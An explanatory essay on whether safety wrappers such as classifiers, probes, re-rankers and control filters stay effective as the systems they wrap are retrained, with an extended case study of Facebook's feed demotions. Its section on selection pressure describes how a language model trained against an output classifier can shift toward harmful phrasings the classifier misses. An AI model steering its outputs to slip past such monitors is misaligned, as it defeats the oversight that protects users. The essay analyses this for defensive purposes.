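# Do Safety Wrappers Stay Effective While the System They Wrap Keeps Being Optimized?

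## What a safety wrapper is and how retraining can affect it

A safety wrapper is a layer that developers add to an existing system to block, change or reorder its outputs so that they do less harm. The base system is the part that produces those outputs, such as the model that ranks posts in a social media feed, the language model behind a chatbot, or the control policy that steers a vehicle. Its original objective is whatever its developers train it to maximize without regard to the wrapper. They usually train a feed's ranking model to maximize engagement, such as clicks and comments, and they train a chatbot to maximize helpfulness or success at tasks.

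Developers repeatedly retrain base systems on the original objective, and the wrapper may stay unchanged. Whether the wrapper still works afterwards depends partly on its type.

### The main kinds of wrapper

A re-ranker changes the order of a recommender's results after the base model has scored them. Facebook's feed has one, and Meta uses it to demote posts that come close to breaking its rules, which means lowering their scores. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) gives examples that include a sexually suggestive photo, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images. A demoted post stays on the site, and people who look for it can still find it. Many re-rankers in the research literature fill the list one slot at a time, each time picking the item with the highest weighted sum of relevance and a second quality (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender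 Systems*, 2023). In that survey the second quality is fairness or diversity; for a safety wrapper it would be low predicted harm.

An output classifier is a model that scores an output for harm and blocks it when the score is too high. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison at home. The language model drafts an answer, the classifier scores the draft as too harmful, and the user sees a stock refusal instead. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes this pairing of a generator with a downstream classifier as common in deployed language models.

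An activation probe is a small classifier that does a similar job using a language model's internal activations instead of the text. These activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes a prompt. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages the result over the prompt. Google uses probes in Gemini, its language model, to catch misuse such as a request for code to break into a company's payroll system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained their probes on users' prompts, so a probe can flag misuse before the model starts to answer.

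A trained refusal is a behaviour that developers add to a language model after it has gained its general abilities. For example, a chatbot may decline to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. Developers typically ask people, or another model given a written set of principles, to judge which of several answers is better, and then train the model towards the preferred answers. Unlike the other wrappers, a trained refusal is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and later training changes those weights directly.

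Control engineers use safety filters, which replace unsafe actions with safe ones before a machine carries them out. In a truck with cruise control, for example, the controller tries to hold a set speed, and the filter requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel to the vehicle ahead. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes an experiment on a full-size truck in which the cruise controller alone led to a collision, but the truck kept its distance when the filter was added.

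A filter of this kind has to predict whether the system can stay safe. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) therefore count a state as safe only if some available action keeps the machine out of danger from then on. They also describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

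Newer filters intervene more gently. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that blends a pilot's commands with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit and none when it is well clear. The filter kept a modified F-16 within its limits in all fourteen test scenarios, including ones in which the pilot tried to exceed them. Those flights tested the filter against a hostile operator, which is a hard case, but not against a controller that is continually retrained.

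### Why developers add a layer instead of retraining

Cost is one reason to use probes and re-rankers as safety wrappers. Checking every conversation with a second language model can double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the base model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues matched or beat language-model classifiers with probes that cost over 10,000 times less to run. Re-rankers work with any base model and avoid the expense of retraining it.

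Wrappers are also quick to change. If a company bans a new category of content, it can update the classifier and leave the generator alone, which is the attraction that Ball and Haupt point to. Separation matters most in control engineering, where proving that a machine is safe is slow and expensive. A verified filter limits what any controller can do, so engineers need not repeat the proof when they change the controller, as Hobbs and colleagues note. (The proof does depend on a mathematical model of the machine, and if the real machine departs far enough from the model the guarantee goes with it.)

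Because of this separation, a re-ranker can only reorder the base model's results, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reordering may do little if those results are extremely skewed. Developers also cannot rely on trained refusals alone. Google turned to monitoring because current methods of training models to reject harmful requests do not hold up well enough against determined users.

### How to measure a wrapper

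Most wrappers that block outputs use a classifier to score each one, then flag or block it if the score reaches a threshold. In a hypothetical example, a wrapper screens 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Wrapper flags it | Wrapper lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful outputs that the wrapper catches. Here it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the wrapper wrongly flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, because an output must score higher to be flagged. Lowering it raises both or leaves them unchanged, so moving the threshold alone cannot improve both.

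With a false-positive rate of 1%, only about 9% of the flagged outputs in the table are harmful, because harmless outputs are so much more common. The meaning of a published error rate depends on what it is a share of. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at about one in ten of all removals and less than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures describe the same mistakes. The second is close to a false-positive rate because nearly all posts are harmless, but neither measures recall.

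AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay the same even when a change to the base system causes the wrapper to make more mistakes. Suppose three harmless outputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two harmful ones score 0.7 and 0.8, and the wrapper blocks any output that scores 0.5 or higher. AUROC is 1 and the wrapper makes no mistakes. If an update then adds 0.3 to every score, AUROC is still 1 because the ranking hasn't changed, but the wrapper now blocks two of the three harmless outputs.

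### How much harm gets through

The number that matters for safety is the leak rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful and get past the wrapper. For a wrapper that blocks, it is

leak rate = p × (1 − r)

where p is how often the base system proposes something harmful and r is the wrapper's recall on what the base system now produces. With p at 0.1% and r at 95%, the leak rate is 0.001 × 0.05, so 50 harmful outputs in a million get through, as in the table. Suppose that after retraining p is 0.2% and r is 90%. The leak rate is then 0.002 × 0.10, or 200 in a million.

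Together, the two changes quadruple the leak, though neither looks alarming by itself. Recall fell by only five points, but that doubled the share of harmful outputs that the wrapper misses, from 5% to 10%, and harmful outputs also became twice as common. Retraining can also make up for a weaker wrapper. If it cuts p to 0.05% while recall slips to 90%, the leak is 50 in a million again, and users are no worse off.

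The word "now" in the definition of r is important because a company that tests its classifier on harmful examples from two versions ago measures the recall it had then, which may differ from its recall today.

Demotions need a slightly different measure, because a demoted post is still visible. The natural one is the share of views that go to harmful posts. Meta publishes estimates of this kind, called prevalence, for content that breaks its rules. They are about the closest public figures to a leak rate for a real platform.

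### The routes from retraining to the wrapper

Retraining can change p, r or both, even if no one changes the wrapper. It can also lead people inside and outside the company to act differently.

In the simplest case, developers keep training the base system on its original objective without regard to the wrapper, and the wrapper's inputs change as a side effect. This is a distribution shift, meaning that a classifier receives inputs that differ from those it was trained on. A fixed cut in score may stop mattering when the scores grow. Facebook could halve the score of a suspect post, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed, Nieman Lab (2021) reported. A probe can lose its calibration in a similar way. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that, in the worst case measured, a model update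 raised the share of harmless prompts flagged by a fixed probe from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC barely moved. This kind of change doesn't inherently favour leaks and may just as well make the wrapper too strict. However, the original objective can still push p upwards if it happens to reward harmful outputs more.

Base systems also learn from data that the wrapper has shaped. When the wrapper demotes a post, the post gets fewer views and therefore fewer clicks, and the next ranking model trains on those clicks. That model may learn to predict that people dislike such posts and rank them lower without the wrapper. This reduces p, because the base system now makes some of the wrapper's correction itself. Or the model may learn very little about such posts, since hardly anyone saw them. The result depends on how the developers treat the missing views.

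A wrapper can become less effective when training rewards the base system for outputs that pass it. Suppose a model can phrase a harmful answer in twenty ways, and the classifier catches nineteen. If the model uses all twenty equally often, recall is 95%. If training then rewards answers that are useful to the person asking and get past the classifier, the model shifts towards the twentieth phrasing, and recall on its new outputs falls towards zero, even though the classifier has not changed. This tendency of training to favour outputs that earn reward, including harmful ones the wrapper misses, is called selection pressure. The model could instead stop giving harmful answers altogether, as its developers hope. Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to avoid the filter often has a result between these two, with outputs clustered just on the passing side of the threshold. Small scoring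 errors there flip the decision, so the wrapper blocks more harmless answers and lets through more harmful ones.

People outside the company also adapt. Spammers reword posts until they stay up, and users rephrase prompts until the chatbot answers. Retraining leads them to keep adapting, because a new ranking model changes which posts are worth making and a new language model changes which requests are worth trying. Kramár and colleagues report that the improved probes in Gemini did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

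Finally, people inside the company retune the threshold. If an update makes the wrapper flag many more harmless outputs, users complain, and raising the threshold is the quickest fix. Staff may also raise it for reasons unrelated to retraining, as in the best public example. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would require much higher confidence from its filters before removing content, and conceded that "we're going to catch less bad stuff". Meta raised thresholds and switched off some automated systems while it worked on them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half, while violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise only partly to this work, so it is an upper limit on the effect of the looser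 settings. In July 2025 Meta also dropped fourteen of its guidelines for demoting content, including those on sensationalist health content and unoriginal news articles, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025).

How much retraining can weaken a wrapper in these ways depends on the type of wrapper. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no amount of training behind a perfect safety filter, one that steps in only when an action would leave the safe region, leads to a violation. Learned classifiers have no such proof.

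### Where Goodhart's law applies

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A wrapper's score measures harm, and it becomes a target when a person or system benefits from scoring well on it.

The law therefore describes two of the routes well: training that rewards the base system for outputs that pass the wrapper, and adaptation by people outside. It does not describe staff moving a threshold, or a base system that changes without regard to the wrapper, since nothing is then optimizing for the wrapper's score. It is unclear whether the law applies to retraining on data the wrapper has shaped, because the measure there is clicks, and the demotion itself has disturbed the link between clicks and what people want to see.

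*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that are often all called Goodhart's law. Regressional effects arise because an imperfect score equals the true quality plus some error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them. Extremal effects arise when optimization reaches unfamiliar cases where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. A base system that trains against a classifier can run into both. Causal effects occur when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as a demotion may do when the measure is clicks. Adversarial effects come from other people pursuing their own goals, such as spammers.

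El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When large errors are common enough, optimizing the measure further can make the true outcome worse. This suggests that a wrapper's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work once the wrapped system is trained against it. A classifier that is slightly wrong about many outputs may hold up better than one that is nearly always right but occasionally scores a dangerous output as entirely safe.

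## Demotions in feeds ranked for engagement

Facebook's feed is the best-documented case of a wrapper that works against its base system's objective. Most of the record comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager who left the company in 2021, gave to US regulators and Congress. The relevant ones are memos, comments and experiment summaries that individual employees wrote between 2018 and 2020. They are good evidence of what staff measured and worried about, but weaker evidence of why executives made their decisions.

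### How a post gets its score

Each time someone opens Facebook, its software predicts how likely that person is to like, comment on, share or otherwise respond to each post it could show. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each post and sorts the posts by their totals. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, list the points behind "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a metric Facebook introduced in 2018. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text five, and a substantial comment 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

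The example below applies those points to two invented posts. The real formula uses far more signals, but the principle is the same.

| | Chance of a like (1 point) | Chance of a reaction (5 points) | Chance of a long comment (30 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.50 |
| Inflammatory post | 5% | 6% | 4% | 1.55 |

A demotion multiplies a post's total score by a number below one. Suppose a classifier flags the inflammatory post as possibly harmful, and Facebook halves its score. The post drops to about 0.78 and still ranks above the photo. A 90% cut would lower it to about 0.16, below the photo. How far a demoted post falls therefore depends on its original score and on what else is in the feed. Meta lists its prediction that a post is problematic, along with its engagement predictions, among the inputs to the final ordering.

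### Why a fixed cut weakens as scores spread out

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the Washington Post article that Nieman Lab summarized, gives the fullest account of why halving failed for the highest-scoring posts. It reports that the average post scored a few hundred points, and that a Facebook data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit. Facebook would have had to halve a score of a billion about 22 times to bring it down to the average. One employee raised the "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

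Scores of a billion were rare. A wider spread among ordinary posts could do more damage overall, and a simple model shows how. Suppose a post appears in the feed if its score exceeds a cut-off, and the logarithms of harmful posts' scores follow a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of that cut-off. Half of the harmful posts then get in. Multiplying every harmful post's score by d lowers its logarithm by ln(1/d), so the share that still gets in is

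share = 1 − Φ(ln(1/d) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log scores, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. Halving the scores lowers their logarithms by 0.69. If σ is 0.5, that drop is 1.39 standard deviations, and 8% of harmful posts still get in. If σ is 3, the drop is 0.23 standard deviations, and 41% get in.

| Standard deviation of log scores | Share that gets in after a 50% cut | Share that gets in after a 90% cut |
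|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | almost none |
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 36% | 12% |
| 3 | 41% | 22% |

To get the share back down to 8% when σ is 3, Facebook would have to divide the scores by 64 instead of 2. If all the scores grow by the same factor, the cut-off does too, and the demotion works as well as before.

Facebook staff themselves widened the spread by boosting posts they wanted people to see. Live video could be weighted up to 600 times, according to Merrill and Oremus. Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes an internal report from October 2019 whose author found that even a 90% demotion could fail against boosts of several hundred times. A post that gets a 300-fold boost and then a 90% cut still has 30 times its original score. Different teams had written the boosts and the demotions, sometimes with conflicting aims, and the author worried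 that the feed was "becoming an arms race".

Retraining alone might have a similar effect. A ranking model with little information about a post will predict close to average engagement for it. As the model gets better at telling engaging posts from dull ones, its predictions spread further from the average in both directions, and the same percentage cut may then move a post fewer places. It is unclear whether this happened at Facebook, because the published documents attribute the extreme scores to weights and missing limits and don't compare successive versions of the model.

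A company could avoid the problem by capping scores, by tying the size of the cut to the spread, or by moving a suspect post down a fixed number of places. None of these would help with harmful posts that the classifier misses, which keep their full scores. "Demoting on Integrity Signals is not enough", an internal paper from July 2019 quoted by Amnesty International (2022), said Facebook might never have a model that catches even a majority of harmful posts, and cited an estimate that the company acted on only about 2% of hate speech. In October 2020 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook proactively identified about 94%, but that was a share of the hate speech it took down and excluded what it had missed.

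Even a well-chosen cut has a limited effect when the classifier's recall is low. Suppose the classifier flags 40% of harmful posts and σ is 0.5, the value at which halving works best in the table. A third of all harmful posts still get into the feed, and the classifier flagged almost none of these.

### What Facebook changed

The July 2019 paper also pointed out that staff could usually tell when a new version of the ranking would increase hate speech overall. An inaccurate classifier can be good enough for this, because comparing averages across millions of posts doesn't require classifying each one correctly. Demoting individual posts does, and Facebook's classifiers at the time would have led it to demote many harmless ones. This is an argument for changing the base system instead of adding more demotions.

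Facebook did some of that. Merrill and Oremus describe several changes to the weights, but they don't describe Facebook changing the size of the demotion or adding a limit on scores. An angry reaction counted as much as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020, until Facebook cut its weight to zero that September. The company also stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people used to game the ranking. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, it capped the weight on live video at 60.

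The change to the angry reaction is the most informative. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation or toxic language. After Facebook set the reaction's weight to zero, they found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while activity on the site stayed the same. In the leak-rate formula, Facebook had lowered p, the rate at which the base system proposes something harmful, without needing a classifier to judge any post. The finding comes from the company's own analysis, and the newspaper account doesn't say how large the effects were.

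Facebook boosted posts that it expected people to share or comment on as they passed down a chain of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the spring of 2020 it removed this boost for posts about civic issues and health, after early tests had shown that doing so reduced false content. Staff wanted to go further in countries at risk of violence, where its classifiers missed many civic posts. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, sets out a month-long test of three measures that don't depend on what a post says: removing the boost for all posts, slowing posts that spread quickly through reshares, and demoting posts that had already passed through two or more. The test covered 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with a quarter of those users as a control group. A comment on the post says that Facebook had already demoted such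 reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content.

Such measures also affect harmless posts, a drawback that a broader change to Facebook's feed illustrates. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked reactions to posts from news outlets of low, medium and high quality and, as its title indicates, attributes a loss of visibility to the algorithm changes of those years.

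### Engagement near the policy line

Zuckerberg's note *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (November 2018) describes a further difficulty for Facebook's demotions. The company's research suggested that people engage more with content, on average, as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they disliked it. The note's examples of such content include sexually suggestive photos that stop short of nudity and offensive posts that fall just outside the definition of hate speech.

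Zuckerberg also argued that stricter rules would not solve this, because engagement would rise towards the new line just as it had towards the old one. He proposed demoting borderline posts more heavily the closer they came to the line, enough that getting closer would mean reaching fewer people and creators would have no reason to do it.

If the claim is right, the base system works against the demotion without anyone intending it. An engagement model learns whatever features predict clicks and comments. If being borderline is one of them, the model will score borderline posts higher as it gets more accurate, and the demotion has to push those same posts down. The size of their engagement advantage also determines how large the demotion must be. If posts near the line get three times the engagement of ordinary ones, halving their scores still leaves them scoring one and a half times as high,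 and Facebook would have to cut the scores by more than two-thirds to put them at a disadvantage.

Zuckerberg gave no figures for the pattern, but other internal findings support it. When Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, they were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. A December 2019 memo quoted by Amnesty International reports that Facebook's measures of misinformation and hate improved in experiments where it removed from its ranking the predictions of what users would pass along to others. The experiments are stronger evidence than the survey because Facebook changed the ranking and observed the result. The survey doesn't show whether bad posts spread because of the ranking or would have spread anyway.

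Creators noticed what the ranking rewarded. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, according to an internal report that Hagey and Horwitz quote. Both sources had an interest in the outcome (BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic), but their accounts suggest that an engagement objective can increase the supply of borderline material as well as raise its ranking.

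### How much demotions reduce reach

Outside researchers can't see Facebook's scores, so they have to infer a demotion's effect from what happens to posts. The most detailed attempt is *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites*, published in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, which examined Facebook's policy of reducing the reach of websites and groups that repeatedly shared misinformation. A Facebook employee had told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty. The researchers used fact-checkers' ratings to work out when each website would have met that threshold, then compared engagement per article in those periods with engagement at other times.

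The median change was a fall of 41% for 275 websites with widely shared false stories, and a fall of 47% for a second set of 168 websites with much smaller audiences. The median fall was smaller for groups, at 31% for 138 groups that the researchers identified from fact-checks and 16% for groups whose administrators had posted Facebook's notice that the group's reach had been reduced.

The researchers found no lasting fall in total engagement that they could attribute to the policy. Engagement with the penalized groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites rose until mid-2020 and then declined, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no such arrangement with fact-checkers. The groups did not noticeably change their behaviour either, with about 10% of their links going to low-credibility sites both before and after the notice. An administrator could also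 easily escape the penalty by deleting the offending post, which cancelled the strike.

The study measured likes, shares and comments because Facebook does not publish views. It probably missed some strikes, so the true effect may be larger than estimated. But Facebook did not assign the penalties at random, and a website may differ in other ways during the months when it publishes false stories, so part of the estimated effect may have other causes. The study also gives only one estimate for each dataset, which is its main limitation for judging whether wrappers last. Facebook changed its ranking several times between 2019 and 2021. The demotion clearly had an effect over the whole period, but the estimates can't show whether that effect weakened.

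A software fault later provided a rough test of what happens without demotions. In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed and could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks but returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), views of posts from repeat misinformation offenders had risen by as much as 30% worldwide. The system had also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Meta confirmed the fault but described the effects as small, temporary increases on five occasions, with no meaningful long-term impact.

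A 30% rise is smaller than the study would suggest. If demotion had been cutting the reach of these posts by 45%, removing it completely should have raised their views by about 82%, because 1 divided by 0.55 is 1.82. A 30% rise corresponds to a cut of only 23%. The fault may have disabled only some of the demotions, or disabled them only some of the time. Demotion may also reduce engagement more than it reduces views, or may have weakened since the study. The published details are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The rise still suggests that the ranking model had not learned to rank these posts low by itself, since they spread further as soon as the demotion failed.

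Facebook has also run this test on purpose. Merrill and Oremus mention an experiment in which it switched off safety measures for some users, who then saw more misinformation, low-quality posts and shocking content. Repeating such a comparison after each major ranking update would show directly whether a demotion was losing its effect, but Facebook has not published a repeated comparison of this kind.

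### How engagement targets shaped the demotions

In the examples so far, the demotion stayed fixed while the feed changed around it. Facebook also adjusted demotions to protect engagement. The clearest example is an experiment that staff called "P(Bad for the World)", which *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes from an internal summary. After the survey about good and bad posts, the team trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad for the world, and demoted them. Users saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often, which, according to the summary, "motivated us to try a different approach".

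In the second version, the team demoted more posts, but each less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than in the first version, but visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the second version. Here the company used the original objective to choose the strength of its wrapper. Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never makes a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

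Zuckerberg applied a similar standard to the boost for posts likely to spread through chains of reshares. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed removing the boost more widely. In her memo about the meeting, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Staff likewise planned to check MSI and visits, among other outcomes, in the *Big Levers* test.

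A rule like this can weaken a wrapper even if each decision looks reasonable and nobody wants a weak wrapper. If a company tries many versions of a demotion and keeps only those that don't reduce engagement, it will tend to keep versions that barely affect popular harmful posts. There is too little public evidence to show how often Facebook's decisions went this way, however, and some of them don't fit the pattern. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero didn't reduce activity, but staff had argued for changes of that kind for more than a year before the company agreed. Time reports that staff also planned to reduce the spread of unoriginal viral posts, which they expected to have no effect on how often people logged in. After Zuckerberg's feedback, they gave the plan lower priority than projects with "a clearer integrity impact".

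Politics also played a part. According to a December 2020 document quoted by Bloomberg News, Facebook's public policy team often vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive figures. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that Facebook restricted a demotion for "hate bait", posts that attract many hateful comments, because it would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, disputed this and said the demotion could unfairly punish publishers for what their followers wrote.

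Haugen told journalists that Facebook did not demote distant reshares more widely because that would have reduced content on the platform. Osborne said the company used the measure sparingly because it affects harmless posts as well as misinformation. The documents show that staff checked how safety measures affected engagement and that at least one became weaker as a result. They don't show that engagement was the deciding reason in every case, and Haugen's claim about reshares is an inference about motive that Facebook disputes.

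### Meta's retreat from demotions

In January 2025 Meta decided to drop many of its demotions and to require much more confidence before removing posts. Zuckerberg justified the changes by saying, in a video transcribed by Hendrix (2025), that moderation had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The penalty for repeat offenders had relied on fact-checkers' ratings, so this removed the usual source of strikes there.

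The complaint about mistakes has merit because harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. Demotions are especially prone to mistakes because Facebook uses them partly for posts that its classifiers suspect but no person has reviewed. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and in 2018 Zuckerberg put the error rate of Facebook's review teams above one in ten for some types of content. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused errors, and pointed to reports that some of these errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Zuckerberg gave errors and free expression as his reasons, so without further evidence the decision should not count as another case of protecting engagement.

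Meta had begun to cut back its demotions earlier. It stopped using its signal for broadly untrusted news publishers in March 2023 and stopped demoting borderline vaccine content that June. In October 2023 it withdrew its general guideline on borderline content, the category at the centre of Zuckerberg's 2018 note, and said it now took a personalized approach to ranking such posts. Time describes personalized demotions as based on users' own feedback. Such demotions may do little for people who enjoy borderline posts and never object to them, and an engagement model will score those posts highest for the same people. The fourteen guidelines that Meta dropped in July 2025 included those on repeat violators, posts with suspicious virality and unsafe reporting about suicide.

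In 2025, Meta raised its threshold for removing posts and reduced its demotions. Posts that score between the old threshold and the new one now stay up, and demotion is the main limit on their reach, so the second change adds to the effect of the first. The Center for Countering Digital Hate predicted in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. The campaign group based this prediction on its reading of the new policies two months after they were announced, and did not measure outcomes.

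Meta's own prevalence figures are better evidence, but they measure only content that breaks its rules. They show a rise in violent and graphic content in early 2025. Many of the dropped demotions applied to posts that don't break the rules, such as sensationalist health claims, and the figures would not show it if those posts now reached twice as many people.

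## Recommenders retrained on data the wrapper has shaped

In a recommender with a re-ranker, the base model ranks the items, the re-ranker moves some of them up or down, and people click on what they see. Developers then retrain the base model on those clicks, and the retrained model produces the next ranking. The re-ranker therefore influences the base model, even though it runs afterwards and doesn't directly change its weights.

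Retraining may lead the base model to produce something close to the re-ranked list by itself. It may instead leave the model's rankings as they were, so that the re-ranker has to make the same correction after every retraining. Or it may move those rankings further from the re-ranked list, so that the re-ranker has to change more to get the same result. Which of these happens depends largely on how the developers turn clicks into training data.

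The studies below concern fairness or diversity, such as whether a music service recommends enough women. Their re-rankers mostly raise items that the base model ranks too low, while a safety wrapper lowers harmful items. In both cases the recommender is retrained on data the wrapper has shaped, but these differences matter when applying the results to harmful content.

### How a base model absorbs a correction

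Suppose artists from one group get 20% of the places in the base model's lists, and a re-ranker guarantees them 40%. Users click on all artists' work at the same rate, so the group also gets 40% of the clicks. Suppose too that each retraining moves the group's share of the base model's lists halfway to the share that users saw.

| Retrainings so far | Share in the base ranking | Share that users see | Added by the re-ranker |
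|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 2 | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| 3 | 37.5% | 40% | 2.5 points |

After n retrainings the remaining gap is

gap = 0.20 × (1 − k)ⁿ

where k is the fraction of the gap that each retraining closes, here one half. If k were 0.1, the base share would be only about 25% after three retrainings.

If the developers then switched the re-ranker off, users would see the base model's own 37.5%, and the share would stay there because the next model would train on that data. Older training data can keep the base share from rising this far. Suppose half of the training data always comes from an archive in which the group has 20% of the clicks, and half comes from current lists in which it has 40%. The base share then rises to 30% and stops, so the re-ranker has to supply the other ten percentage points indefinitely.

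Absorption is mostly good for a safety wrapper, because the base model proposes harmful items less often. But the base model also absorbs the wrapper's mistakes. Harmless posts that a classifier wrongly demotes get fewer clicks, so the next base model ranks them lower, and fixing the classifier does not immediately restore their rank. Harmful posts that the classifier misses keep getting clicks and so keep their rank.

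### Correcting for exposure

Developers can remove this effect by accounting for how often users saw each item. Suppose the lists have 1,000 places and users click on 10% of what they see. The re-ranker raises the group from 200 places and 20 clicks to 400 places and 40 clicks. A model trained on the number of clicks would then rank the group higher, but one trained on clicks per view would not, because the rate is still 10%. With the second model, the group's share before re-ranking stays at 20%, and the re-ranker has to add the same 20 percentage points after every retraining.

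A common method is to divide each click by the item's propensity, the probability that the user saw it, so that a click on an item with a one-in-ten chance of being seen counts ten times. Position also matters, because people click less on items further down. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2020), a paper from LinkedIn, defines a decay factor for each position as the chance that an item would still get a response there, given that it would get one in first place. If the factor for fifth place is 0.4, a click rate of 8% there corresponds to 20% in first place.

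Engineers have good reason to make such corrections, because without them a model's estimates of what people like are skewed by what it happened to show them. But better training data can also leave the re-ranker with more to change, because the base model no longer learns the re-ranker's choices as if they were users' tastes.

### How a base model can push back

Push-back can arise when a demotion changes who sees an item, as well as how many people see it. In a hypothetical example, 5% of users click on a conspiracy video 30% of the time they see it, and everyone else clicks 1% of the time. If the platform shows the video to a random sample of users, the click rate is 2.45%. The platform then demotes it, and the remaining viewers are mainly people who scroll a long way to find such videos. If half of these viewers come from the 5%, the click rate rises to 15.5%.

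A base model that uses only clicks per view would now rate the video more than six times as appealing as before. Its score in the next ranking would be much higher, which could more than cancel a demotion that halves scores. Correcting for position would make the error worse. Nandy and colleagues make the common assumption that clicks fall off with position at the same rate for every item. That assumption fails here because the people who scroll furthest are the ones who like the video most. A model that also uses data on each viewer's tastes could avoid the mistake by learning that only enthusiasts click.

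Items that nobody sees can also work against the wrapper when a recommender is retrained. *LTP-MMF* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) studied re-rankers that try to give more exposure to the worst-off provider, such as a small seller on a shopping site. Recommenders often treat an item without views as one that users rejected. A small seller's products, which start with few views, then count as unwanted in the next round of training and get even fewer views. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of interaction between 512 users and a re-ranker that balanced user preferences and fairness optimally at every step. The worst-off provider's long-run exposure still depended heavily on the length of the recommendation list, because shorter lists leave more items unseen.

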